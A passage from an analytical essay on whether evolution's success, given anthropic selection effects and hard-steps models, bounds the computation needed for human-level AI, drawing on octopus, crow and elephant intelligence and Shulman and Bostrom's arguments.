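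Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They suggest that astronomers could test the alternatives by examining the atmospheres of Earth-like planets, since oxygen should be common on the older ones if their account is right. A delay due to oxygen would favour the evolution anchor, because the anchor counts only the computation in nervous systems. The billions of years before animals add nothing to it, and a simulation can start with as much oxygen as its designers choose.

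### What octopuses inherited

Animals outside the human line provide evidence about the later stages, because the selection effect guarantees only that we will find intelligence among our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. From that starting point, evolution produced animals in both lines that can remember, learn and use tools.

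The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. They also cite a review that judged elephants comparable to non-human great apes. If getting from a simple nervous system to this level of intelligence required extraordinary luck, it would be strange for several separate lineages to have had it.

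They were not entirely separate, however, because all these animals inherited neurons from the same worm. Biologists estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about forty times, but this doesn't show that eyes evolve easily from scratch. Eyes in all these lines use proteins called opsins, and many rely on the same control genes, and the common ancestor already had both. If opsins were a one-in-a-million accident, all forty kinds of eye would have benefited from it. The worm's nervous system may similarly have had some inconspicuous feature that made large brains possible, and we can't tell how improbable that feature was by comparing the worm's descendants.

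Crows and octopuses may also be clever in a way that evolution can't extend to human level, much as a program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards writing novels. The first species to reach human level may prevent others from following, so the lack of another such species today is weaker evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems. Mills and colleagues note that humans may have helped drive the Neanderthals extinct, and that most of the abilities behind human technology exist in other animals to a lesser degree.

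Shulman concludes that there are three main possibilities, which differ in how much computation a rerun would take. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm's nervous system, in which case the original estimate of 10^41 FLOP is about right. There may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans, which researchers could retry with fairly little computation from a saved copy of the simulation. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend. Researchers might then have to rerun the whole of animal evolution many times, unless they copied the worm.

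### Reading the combination off an open safe

Evolution's success supports the three claims about AI to different degrees:

| Claim | Under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| A design for human-level intelligence exists | Yes | Yes |
| Rerunning evolution once would probably be enough | Unknown, though octopuses and crows make some kinds of luck less likely | Probably, or within some orders of magnitude |
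| AI will need about as much computation as evolution used | No support | No support |

Evolution's success proves that a working design exists, however lucky evolution was. Even if we learned that its success was typical, we still wouldn't know how much less optimisation an engineer's method could need.

Only the ceiling depends on how lucky evolution was. Raising it by a few orders of magnitude weakens Karnofsky's use of it much more than Kokotajlo's, as with the compute needed to simulate an environment. In the made-up forecast used earlier, raising the ceiling from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP lowers the chance that 10^29 is enough from 30% to about 22%. But if success were as rare as one in 10^1000, the ceiling would be of no use to either of them.

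Evolution's luck matters much less to researchers who can copy the result. Even if only one planet in 10^1000 produced a nervous system, researchers there could copy it without relying on luck. Shulman similarly thinks early hard steps matter less to AI because researchers can study and dissect the animals that resulted from them.

Copying a brain takes more than measurement, because researchers have to work out which of its features make it intelligent. If intelligent designs are very rare, a copy that leaves out one obscure feature of neurons might fail, and rerunning evolution to find another design would be impractical.

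Progress in machine learning is evidence against the idea that useful designs are extremely rare. The selection effect doesn't distort this evidence, because people would exist whether or not neural networks could learn to recognise faces or write programs. Language models are a less independent test than they appear, though, since they learn from text written by human brains, whose origin is in question.
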